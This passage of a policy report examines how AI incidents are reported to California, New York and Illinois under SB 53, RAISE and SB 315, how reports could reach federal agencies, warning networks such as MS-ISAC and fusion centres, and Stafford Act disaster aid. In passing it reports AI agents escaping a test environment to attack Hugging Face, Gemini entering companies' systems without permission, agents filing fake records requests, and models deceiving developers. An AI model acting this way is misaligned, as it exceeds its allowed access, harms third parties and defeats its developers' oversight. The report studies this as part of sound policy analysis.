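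The report to California is due on Tuesday 16 February, day 16. Cal OES can then learn the same few facts the other two states have had for 12 days. The company may have learned much more by then, but none of the laws requires it to update its report.

The gap would be wider if the engineers had already had enough evidence on the previous Friday. The New York and Illinois deadlines could then expire at noon on Monday, just as California's reporting period began. The company could still send all its reports on the same day, as many probably would. California's deadline matters most when a company is reluctant to report or its lawyers disagree.

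### Risk assessments that officials cannot easily share

Large frontier developers must send New York and Illinois the same kind of internal-use risk summaries that Cal OES already receives. The California and Illinois laws list the recipients to whom officials may send incident reports. Neither law extends that permission to the summaries, although New York's act does.

Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing. Developers tend to use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A summary might therefore describe a model that deceives its developer or an unexpected advance in automated AI research. The federal government is usually better placed than a state to judge what such a finding means for national security. By the time a summary reaches a state, the company has done most of the work of producing it, and keeping it in a state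 office wastes much of the benefit.

There are good reasons to limit sharing of the summaries. Foreign intelligence services would like to know what unreleased models can do, and each extra copy of a summary is another chance to steal it. Companies write the summaries and could make them vaguer if they expected them to circulate. But limits on sharing will protect less than they seem to from 2027, when New York will receive similar summaries for models its law covers and may share them. California and Illinois could allow transfers to named federal offices that can store the summaries securely, which would address the critics' main concern without wide circulation.

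### Three ways to reduce the conflict

The simplest remedy is for the three agencies to agree on a common form, which a company would fill in once and send to all of them. They could do this without new legislation, because the required contents are almost identical and each state must set up its own way to receive reports. The legal deadlines would stay the same, but Cal OES could ask companies to file voluntarily within 72 hours.

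Under mutual recognition, a report that satisfied one state would satisfy the others. The current laws do not provide for this, so legislatures would have to amend them and require that every state receive a copy of each report. Otherwise a company could file only in the state where it expected the fewest questions, and Cal OES might never see a report about a company based in California.

SB 53 already contains a third remedy, which lets developers follow a federal standard instead of California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard violates SB 53 if it doesn't, so even voluntary federal guidance would bind a company that chose this route. Cal OES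 must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

Cal OES could lose its own source of information by using the clause, because the federal standard need not require any report to California. New York has a similar clause but requires developers to send the state a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. Illinois is stricter about what counts as equivalent, and the federal standard must also require independent audits, as Illinois's own law will from 2028. A federal rule without audits might therefore replace the state rule in California and New York but not in Illinois.

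Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a future federal framework could meet Illinois's conditions if it covered audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 created only a voluntary review of new frontier models.

### What happened with cyber incidents and data breaches

The federal government has been trying to simplify another set of reporting rules, those for cyber incidents, since 2022. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), enacted that March, required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber defence agency, to write a national reporting rule. Companies that run important infrastructure would have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred,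 and ransom payments within 24 hours.

CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule. An official told CyberScoop that a delay until May 2026 would give the agency time to reduce the burden on companies and align the rule with other agencies' rules. CISA then had to postpone public meetings planned for March because its parent department had run out of funding (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). The final rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

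CIRCIA is meant to solve the problem that Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes, in which one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The act also excuses some duplicate reports, but only when the company has sent similar information to another federal agency, so a report to Cal OES would not count.

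CISA needed more than four years even with a mandate from Congress, partly because it tried to make the rules fit together before anyone had to report. California, New York and Illinois have no common authority to settle their disagreements, so fully harmonising their rules could take even longer. A common form is a better first step because the reporting duties can continue while officials work on it.

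CIRCIA would probably not qualify under SB 53's equivalence clause. It requires reports from the victim of a cyberattack, while the state AI laws require them from the model's developer. It also would not cover an incident in which a model deceived its developer without attacking anyone's computers.

State data breach laws show how reporting rules can diverge when nobody harmonises them. California passed the first one in 2002, and all 50 states had their own by 2018. Congress has never replaced them with a national standard. A company that loses customers' records may therefore have to follow dozens of laws with different deadlines and definitions of personal data. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* notes that SB 315's incident rules have a similar structure but are triggered by a model's behaviour rather than by stolen data.

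The data breach laws have worked for more than two decades, so a patchwork can last. The AI laws should be easier to comply with, because they apply to far fewer companies, most of them rich, and share a definition. But their separate reports are more redundant, since three AI incident reports mostly give three governments the same information, whereas separate breach notices go to different people whose own data is at risk.

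### Is it better to have one recipient or several?

Hochul called the RAISE Act part of a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, described it as "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are fair, since New York copied the definition but changed the reporting deadline and who receives the reports.

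The direct cost of complying with three states' rules is small so far. Latham & Watkins expects companies that are ready for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois's incident reports. The cost would grow if many more states passed their own rules or if the existing rules diverged. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's office consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident and plans for sharing it. During an emergency, the time engineers spend answering several agencies may matter more than the money.

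Sending reports to several agencies offers some protection if one of them misreads or ignores a report. A second agency might recognise a danger that the small staff at Cal OES had missed, and the Illinois attorney general could sue without waiting for an emergency office to pass on the evidence. But each agency might assume another was dealing with the company. Extra recipients also do not help if a developer decides an incident does not qualify, because under identical definitions the developer would not report to any of them.

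On balance, the states should keep several recipients for reports but use the same deadline. California could adopt a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and all three states could use one form and expressly allow officials to share reports with one another. This would keep the benefit of having a second office read the reports, at little extra cost to companies. The states would still need to settle which federal office should receive reports, because none of the three laws names one.

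## Who leads in Washington, and how would a state's report reach them?

No single federal agency is in charge of AI incidents. As of December 2026, a White House task force coordinates AI policy, the FBI investigates computer crimes, and CISA helps organisations protect and repair their networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses how well new models can hack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers agree to share. A state official with a developer's report has to decide which of these bodies to call.

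### The White House task force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members also include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as joint head and also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, as members.

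The task force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI, keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Fortune's list of these groups does not include governors or state emergency agencies.

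Trump did not say what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Unless Congress gives the group powers, its members have only those of their existing offices. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate a company for deceiving consumers, but it does not run emergency responses.

CISA has working ties to state cyber offices, utilities and hospitals, but according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), it was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. It was still missing from public discussion of the task force four weeks later. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. States could also have trouble working with the group, because CISA is the federal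 agency many of them would call first.

### What changed in November

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left in November. The director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies. Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director and then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. She could not be both acting director and nominee, so Clayton became acting director until the Senate votes on Davies (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). Clayton now oversees the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and federal cyber policy.

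This could help a state's warning reach the right person, at least while he holds all three jobs. But Starks does not report that CISA has joined the task force, and neither does *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). A former CISA official told Sabin that the change could concentrate more authority in the White House.

CISA has no permanent director either. Several senators have placed holds on Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, which could delay a vote until 2027. After widespread buyouts and layoffs, the agency has about 400 candidates going through hiring or clearance checks and plans at least 600 more hires. In October it began a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November it gave staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks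 and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). CISA will still be rebuilding when New York and Illinois start receiving incident reports in January.

### The federal plan for cyber incidents

The closest thing to a federal plan for AI incidents is Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016 for cyber incidents. It divides the federal response into three kinds of work:

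- **Threat response**, led by the FBI: finding out who is responsible, collecting evidence and disrupting the attack.
- **Asset response**, now led by CISA: helping victims protect and restore their systems, and finding others at risk.
- **Intelligence support**, led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence: working out what the attack reveals about wider threats.

A private company that is attacked remains responsible for keeping its own business running. If an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, federal agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior national security officials can order the group's formation, or at least two federal agencies can request it. A governor has no formal power to convene the group, though it may include states.

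The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016 explains how to carry out the directive. States protect their own networks and help organisations within their borders. They can use their emergency offices, cyber staff and National Guard, and can also ask the FBI or CISA for help. In December 2024, CISA published a draft update that would give states and companies a clearer way to take part in a national response.

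The directive also requires whichever federal agency first learns of a cyber incident to notify the other relevant agencies quickly. A state therefore does not have to report to the ideal agency, provided that the event counts as a cyber incident, which must threaten computers, networks, the information on them or equipment they control. The attack on Hugging Face clearly did. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon might not, and a model that deceives its developer during training would be a doubtful case.

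### When the developer is victim, source and witness

The directive works best when an outsider attacks a company that wants help. An AI developer can be the victim if someone steals its model, and the source of the harm if the model attacks others. The developer is also the main source of evidence because it has the logs.

Asset response fits such cases fairly well. In July, CISA's role would have been to help Hugging Face secure its systems and to warn other companies about the software flaw that OpenAI's agents had used to escape. Arnold and Llerena report that the flaw was previously unknown. But someone would also have to judge whether the model might behave the same way again. That judgment is closer to CAISI's work, but the directive gives CAISI no role because CAISI did not exist in 2016.

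Threat response is more awkward because the FBI would need evidence from the company whose own agents had carried out the attack, and the company might say less if it feared prosecution. Federal hacking law generally requires intent, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI for illegal access. That helps against criminals but probably not when a developer loses control of its own agents.

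Intelligence support matters most if a foreign government has stolen a model or is using one to attack, and would add less if a model escapes from a test on its own.

The directive's deference to victims is its worst fit for AI incidents. Federal responders generally let the affected organisation decide when to notify other companies and the public. This is reasonable when thieves hack a bank, because early publicity could make things worse. But a developer could also count as an affected organisation when its own agents cause the harm, and it would then have a large say in when potential targets hear about those agents.

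### What Washington did after the July attack

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). It is unclear what the FBI or CISA did in private. The attack probably did not justify a coordination group, since the known harm was limited.

The more visible steps came about ten weeks later, after Google had also said that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems without permission during testing. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord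 to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these steps requires a company to report an incident to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

He announced the task force five days after signing. Both measures were responses to general concern about AI, and neither gave state emergency offices a number to call.

### From Sacramento to Washington

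Take the earlier example of an AI agent that interferes with hospital equipment and injures a patient. The developer's report reaches Cal OES on 16 February 2027, the last day allowed. It could then reach a senior federal official like this:

1. Staff at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the portal, read the report.
2. They decide whether to share it with the federal government, which SB 53 permits but does not require.
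3. They choose a recipient, because SB 53 names none. The easiest choice may be someone they already work with, since California law gives the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, places at the centre.
4. That person sends the report to the FBI or CISA. Interference with hospital equipment is a cyber incident, so the first agency to receive it has to notify the others.
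5. Staff at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence bring it to Clayton. Nothing in the 2016 directive requires anyone to tell the AI task force or CAISI.

If the people involved know one another, all this could happen in an afternoon. But the report could also sit in Sacramento for weeks without anyone breaking the law, because SB 53 sets no deadline for sharing it.

State staff have reasons to hesitate before sending a report to Washington. California's public records exemption does not bind federal agencies, so the federal copy would come under the Freedom of Information Act. That law has exemptions for confidential business information and some law enforcement records, but staff might still want legal advice first. The report may also be too short to be useful, though the FBI could seek a subpoena or search warrant for more information if it opened a criminal investigation.

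If the developer had given its 24-hour warning to the FBI, federal officials might also have known about the incident for two weeks, and Cal OES would then be sending them information they already had.

### From Washington to the states

Information may have a harder time traveling the other way, from Washington to the states. Suppose the NSA discovers that an unreleased model can disable a control system used by water plants. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for special treatment, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order lets officials share test results with AI developers and researchers but does not mention sharing them with states. It does tell CISA to help state and local authorities get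 cybersecurity tools, including some advanced models where appropriate.

A 2010 executive order lets governors see classified information without a background investigation, but the emergency manager or water engineer who has to act on it would need a clearance. A state is more likely to receive an unclassified alert with much of the detail removed. CISA might send the alert directly, or it might come through a fusion centre, where state and federal officials pool intelligence, or through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which distributes cyber warnings.

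Some warnings may come from abroad. Arnold and Llerena expect the European Union's AI Office to receive information useful to American public safety, and EU law allows the office to share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The federal government would normally make these agreements, so states would depend on it to pass warnings on.

Neither the 2016 directive nor the response plan sets a deadline for telling a governor about an incident. A former CISA official told Sabin that November's technology outages had exposed weaknesses in how the administration communicates about cybersecurity. Another former official blamed constant turnover for the lack of a consistent voice during crises. Both spoke anonymously. The White House replied that cybersecurity was a top priority and that the whole government was working on it. The national cyber director changed between October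 and December, so a state official's contact from October would have been out of date by December.

### Should Washington lead?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government will often have to lead on national security and loss of control, because states often lack the "resources, expertise, and political legitimacy." The NSA can test a dangerous model, the FBI can investigate across state lines, and the State Department can talk to foreign governments. A company trying to contain a runaway model would also struggle if fifty governors gave it different instructions.

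The states' best reply is that only they receive mandatory reports of critical safety incidents. If the federal government relies on voluntary disclosure, it could learn of an incident later than a state office in New York or Illinois.

Both arguments are persuasive, and they are compatible. Federal agencies should direct the response to a stolen or escaped model, while states continue to collect reports until Congress creates a federal reporting duty at least as strong.

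In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) propose requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly to the appropriate authorities and the organisations affected, and to preserve the evidence. They think giving someone clear authority to act matters more than whether that is an AI czar, a new force or an existing agency. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) describes another proposal, which would make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. That would make it clearer whom a state should call, but the designation alone would not force companies to report.

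Cal OES does not have to wait for either. It could agree with the FBI and CISA on a contact available at all hours, send CAISI a copy of each report, and set a deadline of a few hours when the danger is continuing. SB 53 already permits this for incident reports. In return, Cal OES could ask the agencies to tell it when they learn of an incident at a California developer, but it cannot require them to.

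## How do states and Washington warn each other of threats?

States and federal agencies exchange warnings through two main networks. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, sends cyber alerts to its member state and local governments. Fusion centres handle intelligence about crime, terrorism and other threats. Since early 2025 the federal government has ended its funding for MS-ISAC and cut the staff of the office that supports fusion centres. Neither network was designed for AI incidents.

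### How a cyber warning travels

MS-ISAC dates from the early 2000s and began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). A city, school district or police department can join on its own, or a state can buy one membership that covers every public body within its borders. Members get alerts, analysis of suspicious files, a secure portal for messages and help after an attack. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* also lists an operations centre staffed around the clock.

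Much of the information comes from members' own networks. Some members have an Albert sensor, a device that compares network traffic with patterns from known attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors and about 400,000 security tools on individual machines were sending data to MS-ISAC in mid-2026.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a computer in a county clerk's office starts contacting a server that criminals use. The county's sensor matches the traffic to a known pattern and alerts the operations centre. An analyst checks that the threat is real and calls the county, whose staff disconnect the computer. If the attack looks new, MS-ISAC sends all its members an alert with the server's address and the malicious file's signature. Technicians in other states can then block both before the attackers reach their networks.

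Carlos Kizzee, who leads strategy at MS-ISAC, described that last step in the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). He said that when staff help one member with something "novel but trending", they want to alert the rest immediately. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that MS-ISAC also exchanges threat data with CISA and other federal agencies, and that these agencies told MS-ISAC they planned to continue.

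### Fewer members to warn

In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million from MS-ISAC, about half its budget. The rest of the federal money ended that September, and MS-ISAC, which had been free, started charging for membership.

On the day the funding ended, it had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, and only 21 states and two territories remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky left because it decided membership was not worth the price, so lack of money does not explain every departure.

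John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that MS-ISAC's threat information was as good as before. This is plausible because the number of sensors had fallen only slightly, which suggests that most of the governments that left never had one. MS-ISAC can probably still detect most of what it used to, but it has far fewer governments to warn. CISA says it regularly gives states and localities its own threat intelligence. But Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, and he attributed this to lower staffing and budgets.

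Some states have stepped in, and sixteen had statewide memberships by November 2026, one more than in mid-2026. Cal OES pays for state, local and tribal bodies in California to join, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to restore the federal money and wrote to every governor asking them to support state and local cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*).

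Members may also be able to pay their fees from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* confirms that the grants can now cover membership. States must spend at least 80% of their grants on services for local governments.

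But the programme's future is uncertain, so counties can't count on its money when they plan next year's budgets. Early in 2026, Congress extended it only until the fiscal year ends on 30 September. Associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million a year, and bills in both chambers would renew the programme through 2033 (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026). In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress to reauthorise it (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

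### Fusion centres

States and cities set up most fusion centres after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when investigators found that agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. The country had 80 in 2019. Of the 79 that took part in the *2019 Fusion Centers Assessment Summary of Findings* by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 54 covered a whole state or territory, and the others served large urban areas.

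State and local governments own and run the fusion centres, and governors designate them. Federal agencies lend staff, provide grants and training, and connect the centres to federal computer systems. Police officers and analysts at a centre send suspicious activity reports to Washington and receive federal threat bulletins in return.

DHS sponsors security clearances for some state employees so they can read classified reports. But an analyst who reads a classified warning about a water plant has to ask the agency that wrote it for an unclassified version before telling the plant's engineers. GAO reported in 2023 that CISA and other agencies planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the technical parts of threat reports.

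In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsh assessment of fusion centres. Its staff had reviewed 610 draft reports that DHS officers at the centres filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS had cancelled 188 of them, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might have violated privacy or civil liberties. One draft was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Many of the reports DHS published had nothing to do with terrorism. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

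The subcommittee also described a false alarm that could easily happen again with AI. In November 2011, Illinois's fusion centre reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water district's control system and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. A contractor had logged in to the system while on holiday in Russia.

DHS called the Senate report out of date and inaccurate, and said the investigators had overlooked how the centres helped local police. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, also rejected the report's main conclusion. They had a point, because reports sent to Washington are a poor measure of the value of warnings sent to local police. But that does not address the privacy complaints or explain the missing financial records.

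Later evaluations were more favourable. GAO found that DHS's assessments helped centres identify and fill gaps in their abilities, and counted 288 federal employees posted to the centres in 2013. But DHS still could not accurately account for its total funding for them. By the time of its *2018 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report*, DHS was collecting spending data from 15 federal agencies.

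The more urgent problem is staffing at DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, the fusion centres' main link to the intelligence agencies. The office had about 1,000 employees in early 2025. That summer, DHS leaders planned to keep only 275 of them, with about 80 at fusion centres (GovExec (2025)). Law enforcement and Jewish organisations objected, and DHS suspended the plan within days. It then reduced the office more gradually.

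The DHS intelligence office had about 500 employees left by late 2025, according to Defense One's *DHS intelligence revamp would keep it answerable to nation's top spy* (2026). *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democratic minority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, gives a smaller loss of 300 employees, based on a May 2026 briefing from the office. The administration also wants to merge the office into DHS headquarters, which Congress would have to approve.

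Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, warned Congress that any cut to the office's field staff would hurt the flow of information, CBS News reported. His objection is unsurprising, since his members depend on that staff. Still, a centre without a federal officer has nobody on site who can call Washington to ask what a vague bulletin means.

### Legal protection for companies that share

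Private companies own most of the networks that attackers target, and they may hesitate to share what they find. Customers could sue them, or regulators could accuse them of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats with one another or with government, provided they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. States must keep the information they receive out of public records and generally cannot use it to take action against a company for lawful conduct.

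The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly around the end of January 2026, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Congress extended it to 30 September and then to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). As of 5 December, it is due to expire in six days.

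The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also limits government contacts with social media companies about users' speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so he will lose the chair. Maggie Hassan, a senior Democrat on the committee, already co-sponsors a ten-year extension.

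In November, 35 business groups told Congress that AI had made renewal more urgent because it shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. Daniel had seen little change in how existing partners share information, which suggests that a short lapse does limited damage, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That could matter for AI developers, some of which have little experience of sharing threat data with governments.

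### What would these channels carry in an AI incident?

A typical cyber alert lists what technicians should block, such as an internet address or a file with a certain signature. Some AI incidents would produce this kind of information. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and any security team would know how to respond to a warning about those. But an agent can switch servers and write new code for each target, so an address or signature from the first victim may not help the second.

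Other incidents might leave nothing to block. For example, nothing about the fake freedom-of-information requests that Anthropic's agents filed in Virginia would have triggered a network sensor. A warning to clerks in other states would have needed to describe what the agents were doing and how to recognise their requests.

For an emergency manager, the most useful facts are usually about the model:

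- which model and version is involved, and whether the public can use it
- what accounts, tools and networks it can reach
- what it has shown it can do
- whether the developer has stopped it, and whether copies are running elsewhere

In the five days between Hugging Face's account of the attack and OpenAI's announcement, MS-ISAC could have circulated the technical traces of the intrusion, but only OpenAI could have told anyone that an unreleased model was involved. OpenAI might have left this out even in a formal report to Cal OES, because SB 53 does not require a developer to name the model.

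The 2015 act would protect some of this information. It covers methods of defeating security controls, so a developer could probably describe how its agents broke out of a test environment. The act would not fit well with a warning that a model can help people make a biological weapon, since that is not a threat to a computer system. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but Congress should add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

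Several efforts to share information about AI have begun, but states have no clear place in them. In January 2025, CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. That March, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A state emergency office would want similar information, but the forum's members are companies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under DHS. The proposal mentions CAISI, the national cyber director's office and critical infrastructure sectors, but not state emergency agencies.

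In September 2026, MS-ISAC's parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security, started a pilot with OpenAI to improve the cyber defences of state and local governments (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026). The two organisations could also use the pilot to agree on how OpenAI would warn MS-ISAC if OpenAI's agents got loose again.

California could have a warning ready for its cities and counties on the day it reads a developer's report, because one Cal OES centre both runs the SB 53 portal and offers free MS-ISAC membership. The centre probably could not forward the report itself, because SB 53 does not list local governments or nonprofits among its permitted recipients. Its staff would have to write their own alert and leave out trade secrets and anything that could help an attacker.

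Officials should also state in such an alert how sure they are that AI is involved. In Illinois in 2011, a foreign login and a broken pump led to a false story about Russian hackers. A strange outage and a rumour about a runaway model could start a similar false story about AI, and staff at a water plant might spend the first hours looking for an AI agent instead of replacing a broken pump.

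## Can a state get federal disaster aid for an incident that has no location?

A state could probably get some federal disaster aid for a serious AI incident, but much less than it would get for an earthquake. The main problem is that Congress reserved the largest aid programmes for natural catastrophes, fires, floods and explosions, and FEMA judges a state's need for them mostly by physical damage. Since 2025 the federal government has also been pushing more of the cost of disasters onto states. The lack of a location matters less, because a president can make declarations that cover the whole country, as Donald Trump did for COVID-19.

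### How a state asks for aid

A request for a major disaster declaration under the Stafford Act goes through four steps:

1. Local and state officials add up the damage, usually together with FEMA staff.
2. The governor puts the state's emergency plan into effect and writes to the president through FEMA's regional office. Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Review Council Report* quotes the legal test, which is that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments".
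3. FEMA compares the damage with its criteria and sends the president a recommendation.
4. The president decides. He does not have to follow FEMA's advice, and the act gives him no deadline.

A request for federal aid after an AI incident could stall at the first step, the damage assessment, because assessors might have only server logs, contractors' invoices and overtime sheets to work from.

The act also provides for a quicker kind of declaration, called an emergency declaration. A governor normally requests one within five days of realising that the state needs help, and doesn't have to wait for a joint damage assessment. That suits an AI incident better, since the harm may still be spreading when the governor asks.

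### Major disaster or emergency?

The legal definitions of "major disaster" and "emergency" both date from 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service. A major disaster is "any natural catastrophe" or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion" that does enough damage to justify federal help. An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the president decides that a state needs federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or avert a catastrophe.

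Under the first definition, the kind of harm matters more than AI's part in it. A governor could request a major disaster declaration if an AI agent opened the gates of a dam and flooded a town, but probably not if the agent wiped the patient records of every hospital in the state, even if more people died. A disease designed with a model's help would be harder to classify, because the outbreak would spread like a natural one.

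From 1974, the legal definitions of "major disaster" and "emergency" both included any "other catastrophe", and President Carter declared emergencies for the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York and for the arrival of thousands of Cuban refugees in Florida. In 1988 Congress removed "other catastrophe" from the major disaster definition but left the emergency definition broad.

Some other incidents also fit the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster poorly. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* discusses mass shootings and chemical gas attacks, which may not count as major disasters because they involve no fire or explosion. States have also failed to get major disaster declarations for riots. Webster's *Stafford Act and Selected Federal Recovery Programs for Civil Unrest* attributes those denials to the definition and to damage that was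 generally below FEMA's threshold.

The president can refuse aid even when an incident meets the definition of a major disaster or an emergency. President Clinton denied New York's request for a major disaster declaration after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996. In 1989, President George H.W. Bush refused to declare an emergency for the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The mayor of Valdez told Congress that officials had considered the spill man-made and therefore ineligible, although the definition of an emergency does not exclude man-made incidents.

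An emergency declaration brings less aid than a major disaster declaration. It can pay for evacuations, shelters, food and other urgent protection, but not for permanent rebuilding, and it offers fewer programmes for households. Spending on one emergency is initially capped at $5 million. The president can exceed the cap if lives or property are still at immediate risk and the help would not otherwise arrive in time, but must report the extra spending to Congress. The cap is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems when an incident is serious enough to have the president's attention.

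### Can the president act without a request?

The president can declare an emergency without waiting for a governor, but FEMA's training page *Stafford Act* confirms that a major disaster declaration always needs a request. Section 501(b) lets the president act alone in emergencies that are primarily a federal responsibility because the Constitution or federal law gives the federal government exclusive or leading authority over the subject. Clinton used this power within hours of the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City.

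President Trump declared an emergency for COVID-19 in every state at once on 13 March 2020, arguing that only the federal government could coordinate the response to a pandemic of that size. He then approved major disaster requests from all 50 states, five territories, the District of Columbia and the Seminole Tribe of Florida, according to *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster*, a Congressional Research Service report. These were the first major disaster declarations for an outbreak of disease.

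The pandemic is the best precedent for an AI incident that affects the whole country. A president could make a similar case for federal responsibility if a model had copied itself onto servers in twenty states, or if a foreign military were using a stolen one. That case would be harder to make for a faulty AI tool that a state had bought for its own benefits office, since running that office is the state's job.

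But the COVID-19 precedent is less useful for major disaster aid. A virus can be considered a natural catastrophe, even though the act doesn't list diseases among its examples. Calling a computer program natural would require a much looser reading of the act.

### A two-week outage in California

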